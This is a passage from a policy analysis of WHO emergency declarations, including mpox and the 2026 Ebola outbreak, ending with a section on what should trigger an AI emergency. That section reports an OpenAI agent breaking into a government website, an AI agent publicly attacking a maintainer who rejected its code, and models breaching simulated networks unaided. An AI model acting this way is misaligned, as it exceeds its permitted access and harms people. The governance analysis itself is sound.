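Suppose officials can also issue a lower alert, which does 1 unit of harm. If governments heed it and start looking for cases, 180 units of harm can still be averted after a week, instead of 140. If the threat is real, officials then declare an emergency, for a net gain of 170 units. The expected net gain from issuing the alert is therefore 170p − 1, where p is the probability that the threat is real.

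The alert is better than waiting in silence if:

170p − 1 > 130p

p > 1/40, or 2.5%

Declaring now is better than the alert if:

200p − 10 > 170p − 1

p > 30%

If governments ignore the alert, it saves nothing and is worth only 130p − 1.

| Probability that the threat is real | Wait in silence | Alert that governments heed | Alert that governments ignore | Declare now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.5 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 0 |
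| 10% | 13 | 16 | 12 | 10 |
| 20% | 26 | 33 | 25 | 30 |
| 40% | 52 | 67 | 51 | 70 |

Supporters of a lower alert are thinking of a threat with a probability of about 10%, which is too low to justify declaring an emergency but high enough to justify telling hospitals to look for cases. Opponents worry that officials will use the alert as an excuse not to declare an emergency. If the probability is 20%, officials who expect governments to heed the alert will issue it instead of a declaration. That is the right choice if governments do heed it, but it leads to a loss of 5 units if they don't. The case for a lower alert therefore depends mainly on whether governments would act on it.

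### Evidence from past outbreaks

Most governments did little for six weeks after the full COVID-19 declaration, so a lesser alert on 23 January 2020 would probably have prompted few of them to act. Fidler's substitute is a committee meeting, which has a mixed record. The MERS committee first met in 2013, but hospitals in South Korea still had a large outbreak in 2015.

The influenza phases are the best evidence for a graded alert. The phases below a pandemic had plans tied to them, and according to Fukuda, the moves to phases 4 and 5 in 2009 did some good. People may therefore respond to a lower level if they have decided beforehand what they will do when the WHO announces it. The 2016 proposal came closer to this than an intermediate alert alone would, because it included a manual of consequences.

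Some evidence suggests that officials settle on a middle level. Having more levels did not make the highest one easier to announce in 2009, when the WHO stayed at phase 5 for six weeks, or in 2014, when it kept Ebola at grade 2 on its internal scale for four months.

A lower alert might not have been much easier to issue. In June 2014 Chan's advisers feared that even convening a committee could seem hostile to the affected countries, and they would surely have feared the same of a public alert about Guinea. They also preferred to call the epidemic "sub-regional", so a regional alert could have given them a respectable way to play it down. Zhang and Guo object that regional alerts would split the response and weaken the duty of countries outside the region to help.

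The Ebola outbreak in the eastern DRC in 2018 and 2019 is a better case for a lower alert. The committee considered the outbreak extraordinary but feared that a PHEIC would provoke trade and travel barriers. A lower alert might have attracted help while provoking fewer barriers, though nobody knows whether frightened governments would have reacted to it any differently.

Opponents also argue that the WHO already publishes enough warnings. It posts outbreak notices for the public and shares risk assessments with national focal points through a restricted website, which a review committee in 2023 thought served as an intermediate alert. This argument is not very convincing, because the WHO announced the Ebola outbreak in Guinea through a public notice in March 2014, but large-scale help came only in September. A health minister who receives frequent notices needs a way to tell which ones matter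 most.

Zhang and Guo add that a lower alert would not raise money, since even the mpox PHEIC did not bring fair access to vaccines. But this is a reason not to rely on any alert to raise money, including the higher level they support.

### The early action alert

Governments submitted more than 300 proposed amendments to the IHR after COVID-19. Negotiators at first discussed a three-level scale: a public health alert, a PHEIC and a pandemic. In 2024 the officials leading the talks proposed an "early action alert" for events that did not amount to a PHEIC, according to Devex's *Will new global health rules help make the world safer*.

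By the 2024 draft, the intermediate alert had lost its most useful part, the operational and financial consequences that the 2016 review had wanted. The draft defined the alert as "information and non-binding advice", which the WHO could already give. Negotiators then removed the alert, and the text that went to the World Health Assembly referred only to "enhanced action advice". The amended IHR contain no intermediate alert. Member states gave up little by dropping this version, because it would have given warnings a new name without giving governments any more reason to act on them.

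### The pandemic emergency

The Assembly adopted the amendments on 1 June 2024. The text published by the Council of the EU defines a pandemic emergency as a PHEIC that is caused by a communicable disease and meets four further conditions. The table applies these conditions to two past emergencies, using what the WHO knew at the time. The answers are judgements, since no committee has had to assess either emergency against the conditions.

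| Condition | H1N1, 11 June 2009 | COVID-19, 30 January 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| It has spread widely between and inside several states, or is at high risk of doing so | Yes: cases in 74 countries | Probably: cases in 18 countries outside China, with some local spread |
| It is more than health systems in those states can handle, or is at high risk of becoming so | Doubtful: hospitals in most places were coping | Arguable: a quarter of China's confirmed patients had been severely ill |
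| It is seriously disrupting society or the economy, including international traffic and trade, or is at high risk of doing so | Arguable: Mexico had closed much of its economy, but trade bans were easing | Yes: China had closed off Wuhan |
| It requires rapid, equitable and enhanced coordinated international action, involving the whole of government | Arguable: many countries needed a vaccine | Yes |

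All four conditions must hold, so a disease that spreads everywhere but makes few people seriously ill would probably not qualify. The definition thus addresses the complaint that governments made about phase 6 in 2009, without a separate test of severity. A mild disease could still qualify if it infected so many people at once that hospitals filled up.

A high risk is enough to meet each of the first three conditions, so the Director-General can act before hospitals are full. The 2024 draft instead required such spread to be "likely". "High risk" is arguably the better wording, because people may call a risk high even when the chance of disaster is below 50%. But nobody has defined it, and committees have disagreed for years about the simpler word "risk" in the definition of a PHEIC. The members who did not want to declare COVID-19 a PHEIC on 23 January 2020 are unlikely to have agreed to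 declare a pandemic emergency a week later.

The Director-General first decides whether an event is a PHEIC, and then whether it is also a pandemic emergency. The higher status lasts no longer than the PHEIC. An ordinary PHEIC is now in effect a middle level of alert, between no emergency and a pandemic emergency. Having this middle level may make a PHEIC easier to declare. When Tedros declared the Ebola emergency in May 2026, he could add that it was not a pandemic emergency. The middle level may also lead governments to take an ordinary PHEIC less seriously, but one declaration is too few to show either effect.

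### States that rejected the amendments

Amendments to the IHR bind every state that does not reject them by a deadline. The amendments that introduced the pandemic emergency came into force in September 2025, except for the states that had rejected them, including the United States, Italy and Israel. A state that rejects amendments remains bound by the earlier text, so a PHEIC still has legal meaning for it but a pandemic emergency does not.

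The United States supported the amendments before it rejected them. It and 40 other member states had made the first proposals for revision, according to *The United States Endorses Amendments to the International Health Regulations* (2024). In June 2024 the State Department said the amendments fully respected national sovereignty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Health Regulations Amendments*. The Trump administration rejected them in July 2025 as a threat to sovereignty.

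That objection seems inconsistent with the text, because the WHO's recommendations are still not binding. Other critics complained that the amendments were too weak. Nina Schwalbe, an independent observer of the negotiations, expressed "deep disappointment" that the amendments included no mechanism to make states comply with them, according to Health Policy Watch's *The world has won new regulations to protect against pandemics finally passed*.

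### The unfinished Pandemic Agreement

Declaring a pandemic emergency would matter more under the Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty that the Assembly adopted on 20 May 2025. Zhang and Guo explain that the declaration would activate the treaty's main provisions on research, technology transfer, pathogen sharing and the distribution of medical products. For example, drug companies that join the system would aim to make 20% of their relevant vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO during a pandemic emergency.

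None of this applies yet, because states have not agreed on an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them. They cannot sign the treaty until the Assembly adopts the annex, and the treaty then needs 60 ratifications to come into force.

Governments disagree about what a country should get in return for sharing a dangerous virus or its genetic sequence. African countries insist that access to pathogens and a share of the resulting products should have equal weight. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* that they want samples and data to remain under the control of countries or regions. To get access, a manufacturer would have to accept the country's or region's terms and sign a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO.

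One counterargument is that manufacturers can often get a virus's genetic sequence anyway. Pakistan, speaking for its region, answered that a sequence can be available somewhere without countries having timely, lawful and traceable access to it, and that countries will share faster if they can see what they get in return. Pakistan seems right about the incentives, since a government that reports an outbreak already risks losing trade and may not be able to afford the vaccine.

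The annex also depends on the new definition. According to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), the draft described a "pathogen with pandemic potential" as one that could spread continuously among people and cause a pandemic emergency. States were still debating this wording in September 2026.

By mid-November 2026 negotiators had held nine rounds of talks without agreement. Tovar da Silva Nunes, the Brazilian ambassador who co-chairs the talks, reported considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Three more rounds should follow before the Assembly meets in May 2027. Even if the Assembly adopts the annex then, ratification will take time, so the WHO could face another pandemic before the treaty takes effect.

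### Has the WHO gained power?

Zhang and Guo think people have underestimated the pandemic emergency. Tedros had no power under the IHR to call COVID-19 a pandemic when he did so in March 2020, but the Director-General now has a formal power to make a similar announcement by declaring a pandemic emergency. Zhang and Guo call this a "ratchet effect", in which an organisation does something exceptional in a crisis and its members later make it a normal power. The opposite happened after the 2009 pandemic, when the WHO stopped linking national action to its global phases.

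They also point to new duties in Article 13. During a PHEIC, the WHO must assess which medical products countries need and help remove barriers to getting them, and states must support this work. The WHO will need more information about production and supply to do this, which could give it more influence.

Zhang and Guo cite Fidler's criticism that the new level was "a change that made no changes" because it did not settle the main disputes about the PHEIC.

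Fidler's argument is stronger for now. The duties in Article 13 apply during any PHEIC, so they do not show that the higher level gives the WHO more power, and several of them apply only when a country asks for help. The evidence that the word "pandemic" prompted governments to act in March 2020 is also weak. Zhang and Guo could still prove right if the Pandemic Agreement comes into force, since the Director-General's decision would then help determine who gets vaccines. That decision would also be harder, because drug companies and governments would both have a direct stake in it.

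## Should a committee, one official or a regional body decide?

One named official should probably decide, as long as an expert committee soon publishes its own view and a regional body can raise the alarm if the official doesn't. Until 2022, Directors-General had always followed their Emergency Committees' advice, according to Villarreal (2022). Tedros broke with that practice in July 2022, when he declared an emergency that most of the committee opposed. In August 2024, an African agency declared one for its own continent a day before the WHO acted. In May 2026, Tedros declared one before any committee had met.

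### Mpox, July 2022

In the spring of 2022, mpox, then called monkeypox, began to spread in Europe and the Americas, mostly among men who have sex with men. The disease, a relative of smallpox, had circulated in parts of Africa for decades. When the committee first met, on 23 June, eleven members opposed declaring a PHEIC and three supported it. *What is a public health emergency?* (Ravelo, 2022) quotes Gostin, the health lawyer, as saying he would rather the committee "overreacted than under-reacted".

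By the time Tedros announced his decision on 23 July, the number of reported cases had risen from 3,040 to more than 16,000, in 75 countries, with five deaths. The committee had met again two days earlier, with nine members against and six in favour. At the press conference, officials were reluctant to call this an overruling (WHO, 2022). Tedros said that the members had not voted, because they only advise, and that he had acted as a "tie-breaker". Michael Ryan, the emergencies chief, said Tedros was not going against the committee, since it had reached no consensus. However, the committee was not tied, and Tedros acknowledged that the opponents had a simple majority.

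WHO published both sides' reasons. The members in favour thought the outbreak met all three criteria for a PHEIC. Cases were rising in more and more countries, nobody fully understood how the virus was spreading, and far fewer people were immune to this family of viruses than before the eradication of smallpox. Some members saw a parallel with the first years of HIV and spoke of a moral duty to use every available tool.

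The members who opposed a declaration pointed out that the WHO's assessment of the global risk had not changed since June. Twelve countries had most of the cases, and the numbers were levelling off in some of them. The illness was rarely severe, and they thought work with the most affected group could still stop the outbreak. They also feared that a declaration would increase stigma, especially in countries where homosexuality is a crime, and would lead people at little risk to demand scarce vaccine.

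None of the listed objections was that the outbreak failed to meet a particular criterion. Its low severity might be a reason to doubt that it was "extraordinary", but stigma and demand for vaccine are effects of declaring an emergency. Supporters also considered such effects, including more money and political attention. The disagreement was therefore partly about policy, which virus experts are no better placed to settle than a Director-General. Tedros said that the outbreak met the criteria. He went through the five things the IHR require him to consider and took responsibility for the decision.

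The Director-General may have had mixed motives for declaring monkeypox a PHEIC. Clare Wenham, a global health researcher at the London School of Economics, told Burki (2022), in *What does it mean to declare monkeypox a PHEIC?*, that it was important for the WHO to do something and "to be seen to do something". According to *From PHEIC to PHECs* (Evaborhene, 2026), she and a colleague later interpreted the decision as an attempt to regain authority that the WHO had lost during COVID-19. If they were right, concern for the agency's reputation can push a Director-General towards a declaration as well as away from one. That would not make this declaration wrong, because an official without that concern could have reached the same decision by applying the definition.

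The declaration's effect is unclear. Gostin welcomed it but called its impact "largely symbolic". The United States declared its own emergency on 4 August, which, unlike a PHEIC, released funds. By then the country had more than 6,600 cases, and New York, Illinois and California had already declared state emergencies. Wenham told Burki that there was very little evidence on the effects of PHEICs in general, and wanted a study of how governments' policies change after one.

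### The African declaration of August 2024

African governments had a different complaint, that the WHO applied a double standard. Mpox had been killing people in Africa for years, at a higher rate than in the 2022 outbreak elsewhere, without a PHEIC or any priority for vaccines. Gostin thought their argument was valid. The WHO then ended the mpox emergency in May 2023, although the virus was still spreading in Africa.

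By that time Africa had its own authority. In July 2022 the African Union's heads of state approved a new statute for its health agency, the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC). Article 3 allows the agency to declare a "Public Health Emergency of Continental Security", in consultation with the affected states, and to coordinate the response. The agency first used this power on 13 August 2024, for mpox. By then, thirteen member states had reported 17,541 cases that year, 160% more than in the same period of 2023, and 517 deaths.

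The WHO declared a PHEIC the next day, on the advice of its own committee, according to *Public health round-up* (2024). Evaborhene, a researcher at Roskilde University in Denmark, thinks it is unclear whether the African declaration influenced the WHO. The African declaration is very unlikely to have been the main cause, because the committee reviewed data from the affected countries and Tedros had probably convened it before 13 August.

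Evaborhene credits the African declaration with raising resources quickly. The African Union released $10.4 million, and Africa CDC agreed with the European Union and the manufacturer Bavarian Nordic to distribute 200,000 doses of vaccine. By mid-2025 twelve countries had received just over a million doses. But the African and WHO emergencies began a day apart, so nobody can tell which one led to the vaccine deliveries. The African Union's money was also small compared with the gap of about $220 million left by falling foreign aid.

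The clearer change was in who led the response. Under a joint plan, Africa CDC took charge of surveillance, laboratories, vaccination and logistics, while the WHO kept responsibility for areas such as preventing infection in clinics. Africa also gained its own say over when the emergency was finished. *Still not over* (Ngongo, Boum and colleagues, 2025), written by staff of the two agencies, reports that both kept their emergencies in force in February and June 2025. The WHO ended its PHEIC that September, the same month Africa CDC's advisers warned of continuing surges in five countries, including Ghana and Kenya.

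Africa CDC has no more power than the WHO. Under its statute, it relies on states to cooperate voluntarily, and its members depend on foreign manufacturers for vaccines. A declaration could make vaccines harder to get. Evaborhene cites evidence that a similar worry, that rich countries would hoard supplies, influenced the WHO committee that decided against declaring a yellow fever emergency in 2016.

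The agency's procedure also has some of the faults critics found in the WHO's. Fifteen of its 20 advisers took part in the mpox decision. They considered nine factors, from the severity of the disease to "political considerations", but Africa CDC has not disclosed how they weighed these, whether they voted, or how it chose the advisers.

### Ebola, May 2026

Tedros declared the Ebola emergency early on Sunday, 17 May 2026, after consulting the health ministers of the DRC and Uganda. Ituri province had eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected ones and 80 suspected deaths. Two travellers from the DRC had tested positive in Kampala, and one of them had died.

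His statement addressed each of the three criteria, which committees had often failed to do. He called the event extraordinary because of the clusters of deaths, the likely infections inside clinics, the fighting and constant movement of people in the area, and the lack of a vaccine or treatment. The Kampala patients showed that the virus had already crossed a border. International coordination was needed even to find out how large the outbreak was. Three days later, in WHO (2026), he said it had been urgent to act to prevent deaths and mobilise other countries.

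The haste led to one visible mistake. The first version of the statement included a confirmed case in Kinshasa, the Congolese capital, which would have meant the virus had travelled across the country. A second test was negative, and WHO corrected the text the same day. The argument for a declaration did not depend on that patient.

The committee met on 19 May and agreed that the outbreak was a PHEIC but not a pandemic emergency. Its agreement is weaker support for the declaration than it seems, because experts who meet after a public announcement can hardly reject it without causing confusion in the middle of an outbreak. According to Health Policy Watch, the committee's chair, Lucille Blumberg, told reporters, "Our prime aim was to support the decision". But the evidence was stronger by then. On 20 May the DRC had 51 confirmed cases and almost 600 suspected ones.

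Declaring before the committee met saved only about two days. WHO still needed the committee's advice before issuing formal temporary recommendations, which it did on 22 May. Until then, governments had only the provisional advice in Tedros's statement. The larger gain over 2014 was that he acted within eleven days of the first alert.

### After the declaration

The outbreak became the second-largest Ebola epidemic on record, according to the Daily Pioneer's *Congo's Ebola outbreak passes 11,000 cases with 5,387 dead*. The table gives the WHO's figures for the DRC.

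| Date in 2026 | Confirmed cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May | 8 | 80 (suspected) |
| 20 May | 51 | 139 (suspected) |
| 26 August | 5,794 | 2,786 |
| 3 November | 10,668 | 5,198 |
| 17 November | 11,613 | 5,678 |

From late August the DRC confirmed about 70 new cases a day. The committee met for the third time on 17 November. Tedros told its members that there had been more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths in eight provinces (WHO, 2026), and they advised him to keep the emergency in force.

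A quick declaration could not make up for late detection, and giving the decision to a different official or body would not have sped up detection. Anaïs Legand, a WHO specialist in dangerous pathogens, estimated in May that the virus had been spreading for a couple of months before anyone identified it. Early symptoms resemble those of malaria and typhoid, which are common in Ituri. The usual Ebola test is designed for the Zaire strain and missed this one, Bundibugyo. Only one laboratory in the country could test for Bundibugyo, and samples had to travel 1,700 kilometres to reach it.

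Uganda faced the same virus as the DRC under the same declaration, also without a vaccine, but it detected no new cases after 16 July, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). Uganda had started with two known patients and a working health service, and it postponed a religious festival that can draw two million people. In the DRC, fighting had displaced more than 100,000 people. In November WHO still called insecurity the greatest obstacle to expanding the response, and 452 of the 720 deaths in the previous three weeks had occurred outside treatment centres. Sivakumaran Murgasampillay, a public health physician, argues in Geneva Health Files' *Emergency Humanitarian Response ≠ Public Health Epidemic control* (2026) that responders treated security and rural access as outside constraints, although these largely determined how the epidemic spread.

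The declaration didn't produce a vaccine quickly either. In May the WHO expected its most promising candidate to take six to nine months. It was November before its experts recommended adding the first two vaccines designed for this virus to a trial, according to WHO's *Two new candidate vaccines to join Ebola trial as treatment research advances* (2026).

Some money did follow, including $3.9 million that Tedros had approved by 20 May from an emergency fund the WHO did not have in 2014. Völkerrechtsblog's *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026), by the legal researcher Reza Khabook, also lists €15 million from the European Union and about €160 million from Germany, though the German money was general development aid spread over two years. Field teams still reported shortages. The United States, once the WHO's largest contributor, had left the agency and cancelled about 80% of its global health grants.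 Khabook blames these cuts for the loss of community health workers who might have noticed the outbreak sooner. Tedros said more cautiously that it would be very difficult to attribute the delay to funding alone.

Within days the United States also barred citizens of the DRC, Uganda and a third country (South Sudan according to Khabook, Sudan according to Health Policy Watch). Canada suspended immigration documents for residents of three countries for 90 days, citing the football World Cup. Tedros had said in his statement that such measures "have no basis in science". These governments might have acted on the news from Kampala anyway, but their bans fit the pattern of 2014.

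The US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, criticised the WHO for being "a little late to identify this thing". Tedros replied that Rubio might not understand how the IHR work, because national governments are responsible for finding outbreaks and the WHO only supports them. Tedros was right about the division of labour, but it also means that the WHO can't declare an emergency until somebody else finds the outbreak.

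### Speed and expertise

None of the three kinds of authority has consistently been the quickest.

| Event | Director-General | Committee | Africa CDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola, West Africa, 2014 | Waited more than four months to convene a committee | Advised a PHEIC at its first meeting | Did not exist |
| Ebola, eastern DRC, 2018–19 | Followed the committee | Advised against a PHEIC three times | No power to declare |
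| COVID-19, 23 January 2020 | Waited | Almost evenly split | No power to declare |
| Mpox, July 2022 | Declared | Nine against, six in favour | Did not declare |
| Mpox, August 2024 | Declared on 14 August | Advised a PHEIC | Declared on 13 August |
| Ebola, DRC and Uganda, 2026 | Declared on 17 May | Agreed on 19 May | Still consulting its advisers |

A committee that decided by majority would have refused to declare an emergency in July 2022, but in 2014 a committee that could convene itself might have declared one weeks before Chan did. Evaborhene expects a regional body to be faster because it is closer to the outbreak. In 2024 Africa CDC declared an emergency one day before the WHO, during an epidemic that had begun the year before. In 2026 it was slower. IPPS's *Day Zero* (2026) reports that Africa CDC was still asking its experts about a continental emergency after the WHO had declared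 a global one. Two cases are too few to show whether regional bodies are generally faster.

The best argument for a committee is that it brings in outside experts who can challenge the Director-General's staff. The staff includes hundreds of specialists, but they work for the same organisation and may share its fears, as the memos of June 2014 showed. However, outside experts can challenge the staff just as well if they only advise, and in 2022 their written disagreement was probably more useful to other governments than a bare majority decision would have been.

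Two authorities are also less likely to miss an emergency than one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each would miss 30% of real emergencies and raise a false alarm over 5% of other events. If their judgments were independent, the two together would miss only 9% of emergencies (0.3 × 0.3), but at least one would raise a false alarm over about 10% of other events (1 − 0.95²). The real benefit is smaller because the WHO and Africa CDC depend on the same governments and laboratories. In April 2026, for example, neither knew about the virus in Ituri.

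### Legitimacy and accountability

The Director-General can claim a mandate from almost every country because the World Health Assembly elects the holder of the post. The committee has no mandate of its own, and Villarreal calls it a "handpicked" group. Africa CDC's mandate comes from the governments whose people are most at risk, which helps answer the charge of a double standard. But Africa CDC cannot speak for the countries that close their borders or hold the vaccine. In 2022 the United States proposed a compromise letting the WHO's regional directors declare regional emergencies, but the amended IHR did not include it.

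A common objection to leaving the decision to one person is that governments can pressure one person more easily than fifteen. *The World Health Organization* (2021), a paper for the Independent Panel, acknowledges that rich and influential states can make it harder for a Director-General to use the powers of the office. Chan's promise in 2009 to follow the delegates' instructions is an example. But governments can also influence committees. The influenza committee of 2009 heard the same governments' pleas and became more cautious, and many committee members work for governments.

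But one official is easier to hold responsible than a committee. After 2014, everyone knew that the decision had been Chan's. Nobody outside the WHO can say which committee members resisted a declaration in January 2020, and Tedros could cite their division as his reason for waiting. He could not do that when he overruled the committee in 2022. This argument seems stronger than the objection, because people give in to pressure more easily when they won't have to answer for it.

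But responsibility means little if bad decisions have no consequences. Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal (2022) distinguish legal responsibility from official inquiries, and the WHO's emergency decisions have faced mainly inquiries. The World Health Assembly has since approved its first procedure for investigating a Director-General, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHA Approves First-Ever Procedure for Investigating a WHO Director General*. That may help with misconduct, but probably not with an honest misjudgement about an outbreak. *Toward a Common Secure Future* recounts that the Harvard and London panel of 2015 wanted a standing committee to make declarations and a UN commission to hold everyone involved to account.

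The opposite danger is that an official with emergency powers will use them too often. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen (2014), in *WHO decides on the exception?*, describe an "emergency trap", in which such powers make it easier and more tempting for an international organisation to treat problems as global threats. The WHO seems to have avoided this, as it made nine declarations in 19 years, several of them late.

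The WHO's record gives more reason to worry about a Director-General who does nothing, and the IHR still have no remedy for that. An Emergency Committee cannot meet unless the Director-General convenes it. If a standing committee could call its own meetings, or had to meet when a regional body asked, the WHO staff in Africa who proposed a declaration in June 2014 could have taken their case elsewhere.

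## What evidence should trigger an AI emergency?

Officials should be able to declare an AI emergency before anyone has confirmed serious harm, but a model's ability to do something dangerous in a test should not be enough by itself. The most useful evidence will usually be an incident or near miss outside a test. Developers hold most of this evidence, and they may be slow to find or share it. When an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June 2026, the company took almost two months to notice and another four weeks to report it.

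### Definitions of an AI emergency

The legal scholar Jon Truby, in *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, would define an AI emergency as an exceptional event that results from the development, use or failure of AI, could do grave damage in several countries, and "outstrips any single country's capacity to cope". The article probably first appeared in Time, since the Centre for International Law's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose* describes a later article as Truby's second op-ed there.

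This definition resembles that of a PHEIC but also requires that the harm be potentially severe and more than one country can handle. The second requirement could cause trouble because many leading developers are American. An AI emergency might well start in the United States, which could perhaps cope with it while smaller countries could not. The PHEIC definition avoids this problem because it requires only a risk to other states and a possible need for a coordinated response.

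Truby would also include events where people only suspect that AI was involved, or where AI is one of several plausible causes. He argues that an AI emergency would probably look like an ordinary outage or security failure at first, and that forensic proof might come late or never. The WHO acted on suspicion when it declared the Zika emergency without proof that the virus caused microcephaly.

But people could suspect AI in almost any large outage, and the right response depends on the cause. Truby suggests measures including slowing down risky AI services and switching critical infrastructure to manual control. Manual control may help whatever the cause, but slowing down AI services would achieve nothing if a faulty cable caused the outage. Suspicion should therefore be enough for a government to warn others and start investigating. It should be enough to declare an emergency only if the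 measures would be worth taking even if AI was not the cause, or if the suspicion is based on specific evidence, such as a developer's logs.

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) summarises three stages defined by The Future Society, a think tank. An incident is limited, contained and recoverable. An emergency moves faster and needs immediate national or even international intervention. A crisis causes large-scale harm, often across borders or sectors. Under these definitions, an emergency can stay within one country, which Truby's definition would not allow.

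People do not agree on what counts as an AI incident. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, counts an event only if it led to actual harm, and uses "hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The AI Incident Database, the largest public collection, also accepts alleged harms and near misses. Two officials, one using each source, could therefore reach quite different totals for the same month.

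### Capability, incidents and harm

Evidence of an AI emergency can come from tests of what a model can do, from incidents and near misses, or from harm that has already happened. For a new bird flu virus, similar evidence might be a laboratory finding that the virus can infect human airway cells, then a cluster of cases in a village, and later full hospitals. The later evidence is more convincing but leaves less time to act.

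Waiting for harm to occur before declaring an emergency prevents most false alarms, but it can be a bad rule when different people see the danger and the harm. Suppose someone steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The developer may discover the theft within a day. If the thief uses the model months later to attack a hospital in another country, the hospital may never learn which model was involved.

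Gomez and colleagues would act before harm is confirmed if three conditions all hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the source of the danger and its effects. These conditions are sensible, but people will argue over "likely" as they have over "risk" in the definition of a PHEIC.

### Capability thresholds and the 2009 phases

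Several AI developers have published policies that set capability thresholds. They test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, and promise stronger safeguards if it reaches a threshold. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) compares these policies with the four stages of China's emergency framework (prevent, warn, respond and recover) and finds that the policies closely match the first two. This suggests that capability thresholds are better suited to preparing for an emergency than to declaring one.

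The April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, had two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model was Critical for cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or could devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI promised to have safeguards in place before releasing a High model, and during the development of a Critical one.

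In 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra Critical. That December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that both had broken into its hardest simulated company network without help in every completed run. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The institute said the result supported OpenAI's rating. However, it had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra access.

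Capability thresholds are much like the pandemic phases of 2009. Both set a condition in advance, so that people can decide what to do before it is met. Like the phases, which recorded only how far a virus had spread, a capability threshold measures only what a model can do. It leaves out who has access to the model, how well its safeguards work and how much damage an attack would cause.

In 2009, governments had tied their plans for a deadly virus to the WHO's pandemic phases, which didn't measure how deadly a virus was. A government that tied its emergency powers to a Critical rating would make a similar mistake. The emergency would begin even if nobody had misused the model, and it would be hard to end because other developers would soon have equally capable models. It could last as long as the polio emergency, without a goal like eradication to justify it.

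A Critical rating should still change how officials interpret other evidence. If no known model can break into a well-defended network, an unexplained break-in probably has a human cause. Once several models can do it for $168, AI becomes a much more plausible cause, and investigators should check sooner for similar break-ins elsewhere. The rating is also a good reason to fix vulnerable systems before anything goes wrong.

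Unlike the WHO, which applied the pandemic phases to a virus it did not own, AI developers rate their own models and bear the burden of a high rating. OpenAI still gave its models the highest rating, so this conflict of interest does not always determine the result. But a government that relies on such ratings needs its own testers, as Britain has.

### The escalation framework of April 2026

The most detailed proposal for judging AI incidents comes from Gomez and colleagues at Arcadia Impact, an AI governance group, and The Future Society. They studied AI laws and emergency rules in health, finance, nuclear power and other fields, drew up 27 possible considerations, and reduced them to eight criteria. An official goes through the criteria in order and reaches one of three results: "escalate" (mobilise an international response), "alert" (offer information or support) or "discard" (take no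 international action).

| Criterion | Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Was AI a causal factor? | Go to 2 | Discard, but keep the case open if the answer is uncertain |
| 2 | Is the AI system in scope? | Go to 3 | Discard |
| 3 | Has AI given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Has someone taken a dangerous model's weights, with no confirmed containment? Or does the developer lack a confirmed ability to correct or stop a system? | Escalate | Go to 4 |
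| 4 | Does the incident share a root cause with another recent one? | Assess them as a cluster, then go to 5a | Assess it alone, then go to 5a |
| 5a | Has harm occurred in a recognised category, such as physical harm, financial loss or loss of privacy? | Go to 5b | Go to 6 |
| 5b | Has the harm reached level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) on a five-level scale? | Escalate | Go to 6 |
| 6 | Does harm that crosses borders, or may do so, call for international coordination? | Escalate, or in milder cases alert | Go to 7 |
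| 7 | Does irreversible harm in one country have consequences for others? | Escalate | Go to 8 |
| 8 | Was there a near miss that could have caused severe harm, from a failure that might affect other developers or countries? | Alert | Discard |

The list in criterion 3 works like the IHR's list of four diseases that states must always report. It lets officials act on the type of event without first measuring the harm.

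Criterion 4 groups incidents that might look minor on their own. Incidents with the same technical cause, such as one faulty model, count as related if they occur within about 30 days. The period is about 60 days for similar uses of different systems, and 90 days for similar behaviour by different models, because people take longer to notice those connections.

Under criterion 6, confirmed harm in two countries is enough to escalate. If the harm has not reached a second country but is spreading along a route that crosses borders, the official escalates when another country must help contain it or when the harm is irreversible, and otherwise issues an alert. This criterion is too easy to meet because it does not require the harm in the two countries to be serious. Read literally, it would mobilise an international response to a chatbot that cost a few customers in France and Germany ten euros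 each. An oversensitive rule is fine for notification, as with Annex 2, but not for mobilising governments.

For criterion 7, officials consider four levels of recovery: whether anyone can stop the harmful process, regain control of the system, restore it technically, and repair the effects on society. At each level they estimate D, the share of the change that nobody can reverse, from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (permanent). For example, a developer may be able to stop the process by blocking a source of false training data, but still have to retrain the model, and may never fully restore public trust. If nobody can regain control, D is 1 for both later levels.

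Officials rarely know D at first, so under the framework they use the highest value that fits the first reports. The reasoning comes from the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who showed in 1974 that avoiding an irreversible step has extra value when people may soon learn more. Their result supports early escalation, as does a greater loss from delay in the model of waiting. But nearly any incident looks grave if officials assume the worst, and a false alarm can do lasting damage too, for example if a hospital loses a service it depends on.

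### Ten test cases

Gomez and colleagues tried the framework on ten real or alleged incidents, and varied the details to see when the result would change.

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| State-linked hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code to speed up espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| Users of xAI's Grok made sexualised images of people without consent, some of them children, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour | Escalate |
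| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, exposed 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens | Alert |
| About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed signs of possible psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking | Escalate |
| An AI agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code | Alert |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin; AI involvement was unconfirmed | Discard |
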